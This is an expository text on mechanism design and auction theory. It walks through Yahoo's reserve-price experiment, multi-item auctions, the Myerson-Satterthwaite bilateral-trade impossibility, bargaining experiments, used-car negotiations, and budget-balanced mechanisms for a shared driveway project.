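*Reserve Prices in Internet Advertising Auctions* (Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2009) describes an experiment in which Yahoo tried the theory in 2008 on the auctions that sold advertisements next to its search results. Advertisers bid an amount per click for a keyword such as "Hawaii". The highest bidder gets the top position on the page, the next bidder gets the second, and each pays, per click, the bid of the advertiser just below. Bidding one's true value is not an equilibrium of this auction, but the auction has an equilibrium with the same payoffs as a truthful auction. Myerson's derivation therefore still applies, with the expected number of clicks in place of the chance of winning, and the best reserve price is still the value at which the virtual value is zero.

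Reserve prices matter more here than in the sale of one painting. Suppose there are two advertisers, with values per click spread evenly between 0 and 100, and the second position gets 0.7 clicks for every click on the first. Without a reserve price, both advertisers get 0.7 clicks for free and compete only for the other 0.3, so the seller earns 10 on average. A reserve price of 50 per click raises that average to 47.5.

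Before the experiment, economists had estimated optimal reserve prices for several real auctions and found them well above the ones in use. Perhaps sellers were making a mistake, or perhaps reserve prices mattered little in practice. Yahoo could test this directly on a sample of 461,648 keywords, all of which had a reserve price of 10 cents per click. For each keyword, the company assumed that advertisers' values followed a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail. It looked for the parameters whose simulated equilibrium best matched the number of bidders and the average and spread of their bids. The resulting optimal reserve prices had a median of 20 cents, and a tenth of them were above 72 cents.

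Yahoo cautiously moved the reserve prices of most keywords only 40, 50 or 60 percent of the way from 10 cents to the calculated price. It also set lower reserves for advertisers whose ads attracted more clicks. Yahoo gave new reserve prices to 438,632 randomly chosen keywords and kept 23,016 at 10 cents. Ostrovsky and Schwarz compared how each group changed from a 30-day period in May and June to a 30-day period in August.

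The new reserve prices removed almost one advertisement per page. Revenue per keyword rose by nearly 13 percent relative to the control group, but dropping a single control keyword cuts this estimate to about 8 percent. Search volume for many keywords had changed for unrelated reasons, such as Mother's Day and the Beijing Olympics. When Ostrovsky and Schwarz held each keyword's search volume at its earlier level, they estimated a gain of 2.7 percent, with much greater precision.

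Some of the differences between keywords fit the theory well. Revenue rose by about 10 percent where few advertisers competed and by about 2.5 percent where many did. It rose 3.8 percent on keywords with a calculated reserve price of 20 cents or more, but fell 9.2 percent on those with a lower one. It also fell 2.2 percent on keywords with fewer than ten searches a day, perhaps because advertisers pay little attention to their bids on them or because there was too little data to estimate values. The calculations were more useful for large corrections than for small ones. Moving 40, 50 or 60 percent of the way to the calculated price made no systematic difference, so the experiment supports higher reserve prices but doesn't confirm the exact optimum. Ostrovsky and Schwarz (2023) later published the study in the *Journal of Political Economy* under the same title, and again concluded that revenue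 had risen substantially, as the theory predicts.

*Optimizing Reserve Prices in Display Advertising Auctions* reports a later field experiment in which reserve prices raised a large publisher's revenue by 35 percent. The baseline was no reserve price, not one the seller had already adjusted over several years. The study also found signs that advertisers need a minimum number of views. If so, the value of one view depends on how many others an advertiser wins, which Myerson's model of a single sale leaves out.

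### Two paintings

Now suppose the seller has two paintings and one buyer, who values the pair at the sum of their separate values. The revelation principle still applies and the constraints are still linear, but the problem is harder because types no longer have a natural order. A buyer who values the paintings at 90 and 10 is neither a higher nor a lower type than one who values them at 40 and 70, and each could pretend to be the other.

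*Optimal Mechanisms for Selling Two Items to a Single Buyer* (2016) gives the condition that replaces Myerson's. A mechanism is incentive compatible exactly when U is continuous and convex and its slope in the value of each painting is the chance of getting that painting. With one painting, convexity only means that P never falls. With two, it also means that the chance of getting the first must change with the second value at the same rate as the chance of getting the second changes with the first. The seller cannot just apply the one-painting solution twice. There is also no single formula for the virtual value, because the concession to other types depends on which lies they would gain from, and that depends on the mechanism the seller is looking for.

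If a buyer's values for two paintings are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 100, the best separate prices are 50 each, and the seller earns 50 in total on average. Selling the paintings only as a pair, for 81.65, earns 54.43, because the sum of the two values is more predictable, relative to its average, than either value. Alejandro Manelli and Daniel Vincent showed in 2006 that the optimum is to charge 66.67 for either painting alone and 86.19 for both, which earns 54.92.

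For other distributions, Giannakopoulos and Hahn (2026), in *On the Power of Determinism in Multi-Item Auctions*, note that the best mechanism may have to sell lottery tickets for the goods, that its menu may have to be infinite, and that revenue can fall when the buyer's values rise. Finding the exact optimum can also be computationally intractable. Liu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Optimal Multi-Item Auctions with I.I.D. Values*, prove that the problem is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a difficult puzzle, even when every value comes from the same distribution. This holds for one buyer and many goods and, if the seller insists on DSIC, for two goods and many buyers.

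With one good, the best BIC and DSIC auctions earn the same revenue, but with several goods, requiring DSIC can reduce the seller's revenue. Liu and colleagues point out that for two goods, a computer can find the best BIC revenue in a reasonable time, while finding the best DSIC revenue is as hard as solving their other cases.

Exact solutions with several buyers are rare and recent. Mertzanidis and Terzoglou (2025), in *Hallucinating Flows for Optimal Mechanisms*, solved the BIC problem for any number of buyers and goods when each value is independently either a fixed low number or a fixed high one, with the same probabilities for every buyer and good. They guess which lies are tempting, calculate virtual values from the guess, and give each good to the buyer with the highest virtual value for it. If the resulting mechanism is BIC and individually rational, it is optimal. When there are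 two goods with different probabilities, the right guess depends on which of seven regions the probabilities and the number of buyers fall in.

Okada and Mikami (2026), in *Revenue-optimal auctions for two additive bidders with two uniformly valued items*, solved a case with continuous values under DSIC and verified the theorem with the proof checker Lean. Suppose that two bidders each value two items, and that all four values are independent and spread evenly between 700 and 800. The seller keeps both items if neither bidder's total exceeds about 1,407. Otherwise, the bidder with the higher total gets both, unless each bidder values a different item at least 33.33 more than the other does, in which case each gets the item they value more. If bidder 1's values are 780 and 710 and bidder 2's are 730 and 760, each bidder has an advantage of 50 on one item, so bidder 1 gets the first item for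 763.33 and bidder 2 gets the second for 743.33. If bidder 2 instead values the first item at 750, bidder 1's advantage on it shrinks to 30, and bidder 2 gets both items for 1,490, even though bidder 1 values the first one more.

A seller who cannot find the optimal mechanism for a single buyer with independent values can still come fairly close with simple prices. Giannakopoulos and Hahn prove that the better of selling every good separately and selling them all as one bundle earns at least 40 percent of the optimum, whatever the distributions and the number of goods. They also construct a case where the better of the two earns less than 46 percent. *A Bulow–Klemperer Theorem for Bundling and Improved Approximation Bounds for Simple Auctions* (Huang, 2026) shows that adding a second bidder can also make up for not knowing the optimum. If the values are independent and regular, a second-price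 auction of the whole bundle between two bidders, with no reserve price, earns at least as much as the best possible mechanism for one bidder. For the two paintings above, that auction earns 76.67, against 54.92 from the best menu for a single buyer.

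## One buyer and one seller: why efficient trade fails

In the auctions so far, the seller's valuation was public and only the buyers had private information. Now suppose that the painting's owner might prefer to keep it, that there is one possible buyer, and that each knows only their own valuation. They should trade whenever the buyer values the painting more than the owner does. They could haggle, exchange sealed offers or hire a broker, and there are too many such procedures to examine one by one. The revelation principle makes that unnecessary, because if no truthful direct mechanism leads to trade exactly when the buyer values the painting more, no other procedure can.

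In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved an impossibility theorem for a risk-neutral seller and buyer whose private values, v₁ and v₂, are independent. If each value can fall anywhere in its own range and the two ranges overlap, then no mechanism that is Bayesian incentive compatible (BIC), individually rational and free of outside money leads the two to trade exactly when v₂ is greater than v₁.

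### The subsidy that efficient trade needs

The proof adds up what the two traders must earn and compares the total with what there is to share. To keep the formulas short, suppose that both values lie between the same limits, a and b. Let P₂(t) be the chance that a buyer with value t gets the painting and P₁(t) the chance that a seller with value t parts with it. U₂(t) and U₁(t) are their expected gains compared with staying away. The payoff formula from the optimal auction applies to the buyer unchanged:

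U₂(t) = U₂(a) + ∫ₐᵗ P₂(s) ds.

The seller's formula is the mirror image. A seller gains by overstating a value, so honesty costs most with sellers whose values are low, and the seller with the highest value earns least:

U₁(t) = U₁(b) + ∫ₜᵇ P₁(s) ds.

Let F₁ and F₂ be the distributions of the two values. On average over all types, the buyer earns U₂(a) + ∫ (1 − F₂(s))·P₂(s) ds and the seller earns U₁(b) + ∫ F₁(s)·P₁(s) ds. If trade is efficient, a buyer with value s gets the painting whenever the seller's value is below s, so P₂(s) = F₁(s). A seller with value s sells whenever the buyer's value is above s, so P₁(s) = 1 − F₂(s). Both integrals then come to the same quantity:

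G = ∫ₐᵇ (1 − F₂(s))·F₁(s) ds.

G is also the average gain from efficient trade. A trade creates a gain equal to the distance from v₁ up to v₂, and a point s lies within that distance with probability F₁(s)·(1 − F₂(s)), so adding up over all points gives the average distance. The traders must therefore receive U₁(b) + U₂(a) + 2G between them, while trade creates only G. Payments from one to the other cannot make up the difference, which leaves

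U₁(b) + U₂(a) = −G.

Either the seller with the highest value or the buyer with the lowest must expect a loss and would refuse to take part. To get both to take part, an outsider would have to contribute a subsidy of G on average. When the seller's and buyer's ranges of possible values differ, the subsidy is the same integral, taken only from the buyer's lowest possible value to the seller's highest, and it is positive whenever the ranges overlap.

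*Robustness in Mechanism Design* (Hartline, 2026) describes a scheme that illustrates the doubling. A broker charges the buyer the seller's reported value and pays the seller the buyer's reported value. Neither trader's report affects their own price, so honesty is a dominant strategy and trade is efficient. If the seller's value is 40 and the buyer's is 90, the buyer pays 40, the seller receives 90, and each gains 50. The trade creates only 50 in total, so the broker loses 50. The payoff formulas imply that when the buyer's and seller's value ranges coincide, no BIC scheme can achieve efficient trade and willing participation at a lower average cost.

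### The best rule without a subsidy

Suppose both values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Then G is the integral of t(1 − t) from 0 to 1, which is 1/6. For trade to be efficient, an outsider would have to provide an expected subsidy of 1/6, equal to the expected gains from trade.

To find the best rule without a subsidy, Myerson and Satterthwaite write U₁(b) + U₂(a) as an average over the trades a rule allows. Each trade contributes the buyer's virtual value minus the seller's counterpart, v₁ + F₁(v₁)/f₁(v₁), where f₁ is the density and F₁(v₁)/f₁(v₁) is the concession to sellers with lower values. In the uniform case the two quantities are 2v₂ − 1 and 2v₁, so a trade contributes 2(v₂ − v₁) − 1. Individual rationality requires the sum U₁(b) + U₂(a) to be at least zero. Among pairs who trade, the buyer's value must therefore exceed the seller's by at least 1/2 on average, and Myerson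 and Satterthwaite point out that this holds "no matter what the rules of their bargaining game might be". Under efficient trade the average difference would be only 1/3.

The designer has to give up some trades to raise the average difference. The best ones to give up are those where the two values are closest, because they add least to the gains and lower the average most. If the traders deal only when the difference is at least g, the average difference among those who deal is g + (1 − g)/3. Setting this equal to 1/2 gives g = 1/4. The difference d has density 1 − d, so the expected gains are the integral of d(1 − d) from 1/4 to 1, which is 9/64. The rule therefore achieves about 84 percent of the 1/6 available, although it gives up seven sixteenths of the worthwhile trades.

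| Rule, both values uniform from 0 to 1 | Chance of trade | Expected gains | Outside money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade whenever the buyer's value is higher | 0.50 | 0.167 | Subsidy of 0.167 |
| Trade when it is higher by 1/4 | 0.28 | 0.141 | None |
| Trade at a fixed price of 1/2 if both agree | 0.25 | 0.125 | None |
| Trade when it is higher by 1/2 | 0.125 | 0.083 | Broker keeps 0.042 |

The last row covers traders who can deal only through a profit-maximizing broker. The broker offers the seller v₂ − 1/2 and asks the buyer for v₁ + 1/2, and the trade happens if both accept. This arrangement loses half of the possible gains from trade, and the broker collects half of what remains.

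### A game that reaches the limit

Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson had already studied a simple bargaining game in which the buyer and the seller each name a price at the same time. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint of the two prices. Otherwise the seller keeps the painting. Both have a reason to shade their offers. In one equilibrium of the uniform case, a seller with value v₁ asks for (2/3)v₁ + 1/4 and a buyer with value v₂ offers (2/3)v₂ + 1/12.

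If sellers follow this schedule, their asking prices are spread evenly from 1/4 to 11/12. A buyer who raises an offer of b slightly gains v₂ − b from each seller who now accepts, but pays half of the increase to each seller who would have accepted anyway, those asking between 1/4 and b. The two effects balance when v₂ − b = (b − 1/4)/2, which gives b = (2/3)v₂ + 1/12. The same reasoning works for the seller.

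Trade occurs when (2/3)v₂ + 1/12 is at least (2/3)v₁ + 1/4, which means v₂ exceeds v₁ by at least 1/4. The game therefore produces exactly the trades that the best rule allows, and no other bargaining procedure has an equilibrium with higher expected gains.

To build the truthful version, a mediator asks both traders for their values and makes the shaded offers on their behalf. They trade if the buyer's report exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4, at a price of

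(v₁ + v₂ + 0.5)/3.

If the seller's value is 0.2 and the buyer's is 0.8, the price is 0.5. A buyer with value 0.8 who faces an honest seller has an expected gain of 0.151 from reporting honestly and 0.140 from claiming 0.65. The price and the minimum gap of 1/4 between the values already include the shading, so the traders have no reason to shade their reports.

The game has many other equilibria. In one, every buyer offers 0 and every seller asks for 1, so nothing is ever sold, and nobody gains by changing their price alone. In another, buyers and sellers willing to trade at 1/2 name that price and the others name prices at which no deal can happen, so every sale takes place at 1/2.

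### How much can be lost at worst

Economists call the gains from efficient trade the first best, and the most that any BIC and individually rational mechanism can achieve without a subsidy the second best. The second best is 84 percent of the first best in the uniform case. In Myerson's mediation example from earlier, where the seller's value is 0 or 80 and the buyer's is 20 or 100, it is about 95 percent, or 33.33 out of 35. This share can be much lower for other distributions, and for almost forty years nobody had proved that it always stays above some fixed positive level.

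Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that, with independent private values, the second best is always at least half of the first best, whatever the two distributions, and that no higher fraction holds in general. Deng, Mao, Sivan and Wang gave the first guarantee in 2022, a fraction of about 0.12, by studying a mechanism in which a randomly chosen trader makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Later work raised it to 0.317, while a known example ruled out any guarantee above 0.736.

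The proof deducts α from a rule's gains from trade for each dollar of deficit. By a standard duality argument, it is enough to find, for every α, a rule whose gains plus α times its budget surplus come to at least half of the first best. Liu and colleagues build such a rule one buyer type at a time, from the lowest value to the highest. For each type, they copy the previous type's trades and then add trades with the cheapest sellers until the required inequality holds. Every trade granted to a low-value buyer increases what the designer owes to all higher types, so an early addition could make a later one impossible. They rule this out by proving that any failure would imply a failure in a shorter example.

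In the examples that approach one half, there is a positive probability that the seller has the lowest possible value and a positive probability that the buyer has the highest. A deal between these two types produces a budget surplus. The best mechanism spends that surplus on deals in which the seller has the lowest value or the buyer has the highest, and gives up all the gains from trade between intermediate types. *Second-Best Trade Is Half Efficient in Multidimensional Markets* (2026) extends the guarantee of one half to a general class of two-sided markets in which traders' private information has several dimensions.

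### Where the theorem does not apply

If the buyer's lowest possible value is above the seller's highest, any fixed price in between gives efficient trade, because neither trader needs to reveal anything. The theorem also assumes that every value within each range is possible. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's value is 1 or 4 and the buyer's is 0 or 3, each with probability one half. The only worthwhile trade is between a seller at 1 and a buyer at 3, and a fixed price of 2 achieves it. If there is even a small positive density over both entire ranges, fully efficient trade becomes impossible again. The loss can still be very small, since a price of 2 would miss only the rare trades involving intermediate values.

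Trade can be inefficient even when each trader has only two possible types. In the mediation example, trade is worthwhile in three of the four combinations of values, but no single price is acceptable to both traders in all three. Myerson shows that no symmetric plan produces trade more often than the altered plan described earlier, under which a worthwhile trade still fails to happen one time in twelve.

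The payoff formulas assume that payoffs are linear in money. Garratt and Pycia (2015), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, drop this assumption and let people value the painting more when they are richer. In their simplest example, a person of type θ who has m dollars gets a payoff of m without the painting and (1 + θ)m with it. Suppose the seller has type 0.2, the buyer has type 0.5, and each has 100 dollars. They toss a coin, and the winner gets the painting and all 200 dollars. The seller goes from a payoff of 120 to an even chance of 240, which is worth the same. The buyer goes from 100 to an even chance of 300, which is worth 150. Neither person reports a type, so neither can gain by lying.

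The lottery is efficient because money and the painting are worth more together under these payoffs. Every efficient arrangement therefore gives both to the same person, and these arrangements differ only in how likely each person is to win. "Efficient" here means that no other arrangement, including a lottery, would make one trader better off without hurting the other, so the painting need not go to whoever has the higher type. Garratt and Pycia prove a more general result for risk-averse traders who would pay more for the good if they were richer. For every division of money between the traders except one, efficient trade without a subsidy is possible as long as their payoffs do not depend too strongly on their private information. The range of cases narrows as payoffs approach the linear ones that Myerson and Satterthwaite assumed.

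Whether trade can be efficient also depends on who owns the asset at the start. Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer showed in 1987 that partners who each own part of an asset can often dissolve the partnership efficiently. Suppose that two partners own shares r and 1 − r of the painting, and that their values are again uniform from 0 to 1. Efficiency requires the partner with the higher value to end up with all of it. A partner with share r and value t wins with probability t, so this partner's holding changes by t − r on average. A partner whose value equals r neither buys nor sells on average and gains the least. By the payoff formula, a partner with value t must gain (t − r)²/2 more than this minimum. Averaged over both partners' possible values, these payments for honesty total (r³ + (1 − r)³)/3, while the available gains average 1/6.

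With a single owner, r is 1 and the payments come to 1/3, which leaves the same shortfall of 1/6 as before. With equal shares they come to only 1/12, half of what is available. The partners can dissolve efficiently as long as the smaller share is at least about 21 percent. A partner who owns half the painting does not know whether they will buy or sell, so overstating and understating their value are both risky. When the shares are equal, a sealed-bid auction is enough. Each partner bids a price for the whole painting, and the higher bidder buys the other half at half their own bid. Partners who bid their true value can never end up worse off, so everyone is willing to take part.

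### Bargaining in the laboratory

Roy Radner and Andrew Schotter's *The Sealed Bid Mechanism* (1989) reports eight experiments on the split-the-difference game. Subjects captured a large part of the gains from trade, and their offers broadly followed the straight-line schedules of Chatterjee and Samuelson's equilibrium. That result is more impressive because the game has many other equilibria, some much less efficient.

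Valley, Thompson and colleagues (2002), in *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games*, found that people who talked before making offers did better than any equilibrium allows, especially when they met face to face. Pairs agreed on a single price that reflected both of their values, and both then named it. McGinn, Thompson and Bazerman (2003), in *Dyadic Processes of Disclosure and Reciprocity in Bargaining with Communication*, compared face-to-face talk, written messages and no communication, and again found that communication helped people do better than the theory predicts. Both studies used the uniform distributions for which the theoretical limit is 84 percent. Crawford (1998), in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*, notes that in an early version of the work by Valley and colleagues, people who exchanged written messages also often exceeded the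 limit.

The theorem covers conversation, since talk followed by offers is a bargaining procedure. People who exceed the limit must therefore violate one of its assumptions, most likely the assumption that lying carries no penalty. Suppose that values are spread evenly between 0 and 100 dollars and that two people agree to tell the truth and split the difference. A buyer with value 100 expects 25 dollars from keeping the agreement and 33.33 from claiming a value of 66.67. At any value, the best lie earns a third more than honesty. Those who tell the truth give up money, perhaps because they dislike lying, care about the other person or fear that their face will give them away. If such concerns are worth more than 8.33 dollars to every trader, honest reporting is an equilibrium and trade can be fully efficient. Valley and colleagues suggested something similar in the early version, that even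 anonymous conversation may not be cheap talk. The experiments don't contradict the theorem, but they show that payoffs in money alone can be a poor description of what people care about when they bargain face to face.

Letting the buyer and seller talk does not always make trade efficient. Possajennikov and Saran (2018), in *Inefficiency in Private Value Bargaining with Naive Players*, gave sellers a cost of 10 or 70 and buyers a value of 30 or 90, with equal chances. A fully efficient equilibrium exists, in which sellers with cost 10 and buyers with value 30 name a price of 30 and the others name 70. It is fragile because a seller with cost 10 expects a profit of 30 from naming either price, and a buyer with value 30 earns nothing. The subjects did not reach this equilibrium. Face-to-face talk improved efficiency, but trade was still not fully efficient because a substantial minority misstated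 their values and some of their negotiations collapsed.

Possajennikov and Saran also told some subjects that their partner might be a computer that always bid its true value. This did not change how much people shaded their own offers. When the instructions asked for a statement of value instead of a bid, some people reported honestly more often, although the two versions are the same game in theory. The change was too small to affect efficiency. Possajennikov and Saran think that a model in which people reason only one or two steps ahead, and then adjust as they learn, explains the offers better than equilibrium does.

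Even a subsidy may not produce honest offers. Parco and Murphy tested one in *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* (2012), with 40 students who each bargained for 50 rounds with changing, anonymous partners. A successful pair traded at the midpoint of their offers, and each also received a bonus equal to half the difference between the offers. The buyer therefore earned their own value minus the seller's offer, and the seller earned the buyer's offer minus their own value. This is the scheme in which the broker loses money on every trade, and honesty is a dominant strategy. An earlier experiment with the same bonus had found much less honesty than the theory predicts, possibly because the instructions were confusing. Parco and Murphy therefore told the students that their own offer affected only whether a deal took place, but the students still shaded their offers.

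### Used cars

In laboratory bargaining, the experimenter assigns the subjects' values. Larsen (2020), in *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, instead studied about 265,000 negotiations between professionals in the American wholesale used-car market, where dealers buy from other dealers, rental companies and banks. Each car first goes through an ascending auction with a secret reserve price. If the bidding stops short of the reserve, the seller and the highest bidder exchange offers. The data include every offer, even when the two sides failed to agree.

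Theory offers no general solution for a game of alternating offers in which both sides have private information, so Larsen could not calculate how traders should behave. He relied instead on the revelation principle. Whatever equilibrium the traders were playing corresponds to some direct mechanism, and he could infer from the data which combinations of buyer and seller types trade under that mechanism. He estimated buyers' values from the auction bids, but he could only bound sellers' values, using their responses to the auction price, so most of his results are ranges.

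Private information alone would cause only a small loss. The best feasible mechanism would fall short of fully efficient trade by only about 9 to 59 dollars per negotiation, because nearly all the deals it misses offer little gain. Actual bargaining did much worse, falling short of that mechanism by 377 to 1,123 dollars for cars from dealers and by 223 to 834 dollars for cars from large fleets and leasing companies. It lost 17 to 23 percent of the gains from fully efficient trade on dealer cars and 12 to 20 percent on fleet and leasing cars. About 35 percent of negotiations ended without a deal, and in more than half of those the buyer valued the car more than the seller did.

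Larsen suggests several reasons for the gap. The traders may have settled into one of the game's less efficient equilibria, or the exchange of offers may be wasteful in every equilibrium. Ordinary businesses may also be unable to achieve the theoretical optimum, because it requires rules that are hard to understand and a designer who knows the distributions of the traders' values. In the split-the-difference game, for instance, the 1/4 and 1/12 in the offers come from the uniform distribution, and the offers would be different under other distributions.

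## A shared project: what Bayesian incentives achieve that dominant strategies cannot

So far, the choice between Bayesian incentive compatibility (BIC) and the stricter dominant-strategy incentive compatibility (DSIC) has made little difference. Myerson searched all BIC auctions of a single good and found an optimal one that is also DSIC. Efficient trade between one buyer and one seller is impossible even under BIC. The choice matters more when one decision affects several people and no outsider can put in or take out money.

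Suppose two neighbors share a driveway and must decide whether to repave it, splitting the cost equally. Each neighbor's net value, θ₁ or θ₂, is what the new surface is worth to them minus half the cost. The two values are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. Repaving is efficient when θ₁ + θ₂ is positive, which happens half the time. The sum then averages 2/3, so the efficient rule produces an average gain of 1/3. If the designer simply asks for the values and repaves when their sum is positive, anyone with a positive value will claim 1 and everyone else will claim −1.

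### Payments that make honesty dominant

The pivotal mechanism, the best-known Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, charges people only when their report changes the decision, and the charge equals the loss that the change causes the others. Suppose neighbor 2 reports −0.3, which on its own would leave the old driveway in place. If neighbor 1 reports more than 0.3, the work goes ahead and neighbor 1 pays 0.3. If neighbor 1 reports less, the driveway stays as it is and neighbor 1 pays nothing. Neighbor 1 therefore faces a fixed price of 0.3 for the work, and an honest report buys it exactly when neighbor 1 values it above that price. If neighbor 2 reports 0.3 instead, neighbor 1 faces the same price for stopping the work. In both cases, neighbor 1 does best by reporting honestly, whether or not neighbor 2 is telling the truth.

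A neighbor pays only when the two values have opposite signs, which happens half the time. The one whose value is further from zero then pays the absolute value of the other's. This payment is the smaller of two numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so it averages 1/3. The mechanism therefore collects 1/6 on average, half of what the project is worth to the neighbors.

Handing this money back would spoil the incentives. In any efficient DSIC mechanism, neighbor 1 must receive some amount h₁(θ₂) that neighbor 1's own report cannot influence, plus θ₂ if the work goes ahead, and the same holds for neighbor 2 with the roles reversed. For the two payments to cancel out, the total gain, which is θ₁ + θ₂ if the work goes ahead and zero otherwise, must equal −h₁(θ₂) − h₂(θ₁). Suppose each value is either 0.5 or −0.5. The gain is 1 when both are 0.5 and 0 in the other three cases. If the gain were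 one function of θ₁ plus another of θ₂, the gains in the cases (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5) would have the same sum as the gains in the two mixed cases. The first sum is 1 and the second is 0, so the payments cannot cancel out in every case.

Even a partial refund would sometimes cause a deficit. The pivotal mechanism collects nothing when the two values have the same sign, so the refunds must total zero or less in those cases to avoid a deficit. Each refund depends on only one report, so its average over those cases equals its average over all cases. The total refund therefore cannot be positive on average.

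Economists trace the general result to Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont in the late 1970s. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, in *Incentives and Incomplete Information* (1979), mention one exception, payoffs of a particular quadratic form, and *Balanced Ranking Mechanisms* (2016) cites another, a problem of scheduling jobs in sequence. Green and Laffont also proved that if everyone must be willing to take part, no efficient DSIC rule exists even when the designer may keep a surplus, a result that *Information Requirements for Resolving Implementation Impossibilities* (2026) restates.

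D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet also report a calculation by Green and Laffont in which the imbalance becomes negligible on average as the group grows. This is less reassuring when values average zero, as they do here, because the gain per person shrinks along with the money collected per person, and the mechanism still takes about half of that gain.

A designer who insists on both DSIC and a balanced budget must accept worse decisions. *Efficiency and Budget Balance in General Quasi-linear Domains* (2016) shows that, among rules that maximize a weighted sum of values, a balanced one must give at least one agent zero weight. In a larger group, that agent can receive what the others pay. With two neighbors, one of them therefore decides alone, for an average gain of 1/4. Repaving only when both want it also yields 1/4, without any payments.

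Both rules beat the pivotal mechanism, which makes better decisions but leaves the neighbors only 1/6 after payments. *Why Voting?* (Drexl and Kleiner, 2018) proves a general version of this result for committees that decide on one proposal. If money paid to outsiders counts as a loss and valuations have regular distributions, the best DSIC rule that treats members alike is qualified majority voting without payments.

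### Paying for the expected effect

D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet found that an efficient mechanism can balance its budget under the Bayesian standard. Kenneth Arrow published the same solution in 1979, and economists often call it the AGV mechanism or the expected-externality mechanism. The designer pays each agent the average effect of their report on the others, whereas the pivotal mechanism uses the actual effect.

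If neighbor 1 reports r, the work goes ahead whenever neighbor 2's value is above −r. The average effect on neighbor 2 is the integral of x/2 from −r to 1, which is

(1 − r²)/4.

The designer pays this amount to neighbor 1 and charges it to neighbor 2, then does the same with the roles reversed. Neighbor 1 receives a net (r₂² − r₁²)/4 and neighbor 2 receives a net (r₁² − r₂²)/4, so the payments sum to zero for every pair of reports. The neighbor whose report is larger in absolute value pays the other. If the values are 0.8 and −0.2, the work goes ahead and neighbor 1 pays 0.15 to neighbor 2.

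Against an honest neighbor, a report of r leads to repaving with probability (1 + r)/2. The charge for the other's report averages 1/6. Someone with value θ who reports r therefore expects

θ(1 + r)/2 + (1 − r²)/4 − 1/6 = [(1 + θ)² − (θ − r)²]/4 − 1/6.

The agent's expected payoff is largest at r = θ, and misreporting by δ lowers it by δ²/4. The same reasoning works for any number of agents. Once an agent receives the expected effect of their report on the others, their expected payoff equals the group's expected total gain, apart from a term they cannot influence. An honest report leads to the decision that maximizes that total.

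The payment depends on the other neighbor's likely values, so honesty is no longer a dominant strategy. A neighbor with value 0.4 who learned that the other had reported 0.5 would report 0. The work would still go ahead, and the payment they receive would rise from 0.0225 to 0.0625.

### Who would rather stay out

An honest neighbor with value θ has an expected payoff of (θ + 1)²/4 − 1/6. This is negative for values below about −0.18, so 41 percent of neighbors expect to lose by taking part. A neighbor with value −1 always prevents the work but, because that is the most extreme report possible, pays 1/6 on average to keep the driveway they already had. If either neighbor could refuse to take part and keep the old driveway at no cost, many would refuse.

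Different payments would not solve the problem, because this is the uniform case of bilateral trade apart from scale, and no balanced BIC mechanism in that case is both efficient and acceptable to everyone. As in bilateral trade, the best balanced rule that everyone accepts achieves 84 percent of the efficient gain. Under that rule, the repaving goes ahead only when the two values sum to at least 1/2.

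| Rule | Work goes ahead when | Gain from the decision | Money lost | Left for the neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pivotal payments (DSIC) | The values sum to more than 0 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Both must agree, no payments (DSIC) | Both values are above 0 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.250 |
| Expected-externality payments (BIC) | The values sum to more than 0 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Best balanced BIC rule if either can refuse | The values sum to at least 0.5 | 0.281 | 0 | 0.281 |

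George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that when people can refuse to take part and the cost of a public good grows with the group, the chance of providing the good can fall to zero as the group grows, even if the good is worth its cost.

The result also depends on what happens to someone who stays out. Suppose the other neighbor would then decide for both, with the cost still split equally. A neighbor with value θ would expect θ/2 from staying out and θ²/4 + 1/12 more than that from the expected-externality mechanism, so everyone would take part.

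### What the agents have to believe

The formula (1 − r²)/4 is correct only for values spread evenly between −1 and 1. Suppose the designer uses it when neighbor 2's value is actually equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and neighbor 1 knows this. If neighbor 1's value is −0.3, their best report is −0.6. When neighbor 2's value is 0.5, the driveway then isn't repaved, although repaving would be worth 0.2 to the pair. Under the pivotal mechanism, neighbor 1 would still have had a reason to be honest.

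D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet first prove their result under independence, which implies that everyone knows everyone else's beliefs. For finite sets of types, they prove that a weaker condition is enough. An agent who lies changes how often each combination of reports occurs. In essence, the condition rules out any such change that every agent could have produced by some pattern of lying.

The condition matters because the budget must balance. Suppose the two neighbors' reports agree suspiciously often, and either neighbor could have caused exactly this pattern by lying. The designer cannot punish both, because a fine on one must be paid to the other. If only one of them could have caused it, the designer can fine that neighbor and give the money to the other. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet left open whether their condition is necessary as well as sufficient. They suggest that agents could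 use early evidence to agree on a class of acceptable beliefs, and that the designer could then reject any report that does not fit.

### Collusion and fragile honesty

The 1979 theorem shows that honesty is an equilibrium, but people might still settle on something else. Endre Csóka and co-authors made this objection in 2024, and Csóka restates it with a small example in *From the Social Choice Problem to a Collusion-Proof Tendering Mechanism* (2026). Three people each value a project at −6 or 10 with equal probability, and the project goes ahead if at least two report 10. The expected-externality payments are small. For instance, if two people report 10, each of them receives 1 and the third pays 2.

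Suppose agents 1 and 2 have values −6 and 10 and agree to both report 10. If agent 3 reports −6, the joint payoff of agents 1 and 2 rises from 1 to 6, because the project now goes ahead. If agent 3 reports 10, their joint payoff rises from 3 to 4. Agent 2 has to compensate agent 1, but the joint gain is large enough to leave both better off. Csóka mentions a stronger example in which both colluders gain without any side payment.

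Dominant strategies do not prevent collusion either. Under the pivotal mechanism, two neighbors with values 0.8 and −0.2 can agree that the second will report 0.1. The work still goes ahead, and the first avoids a payment of 0.2. The two can share the saving.

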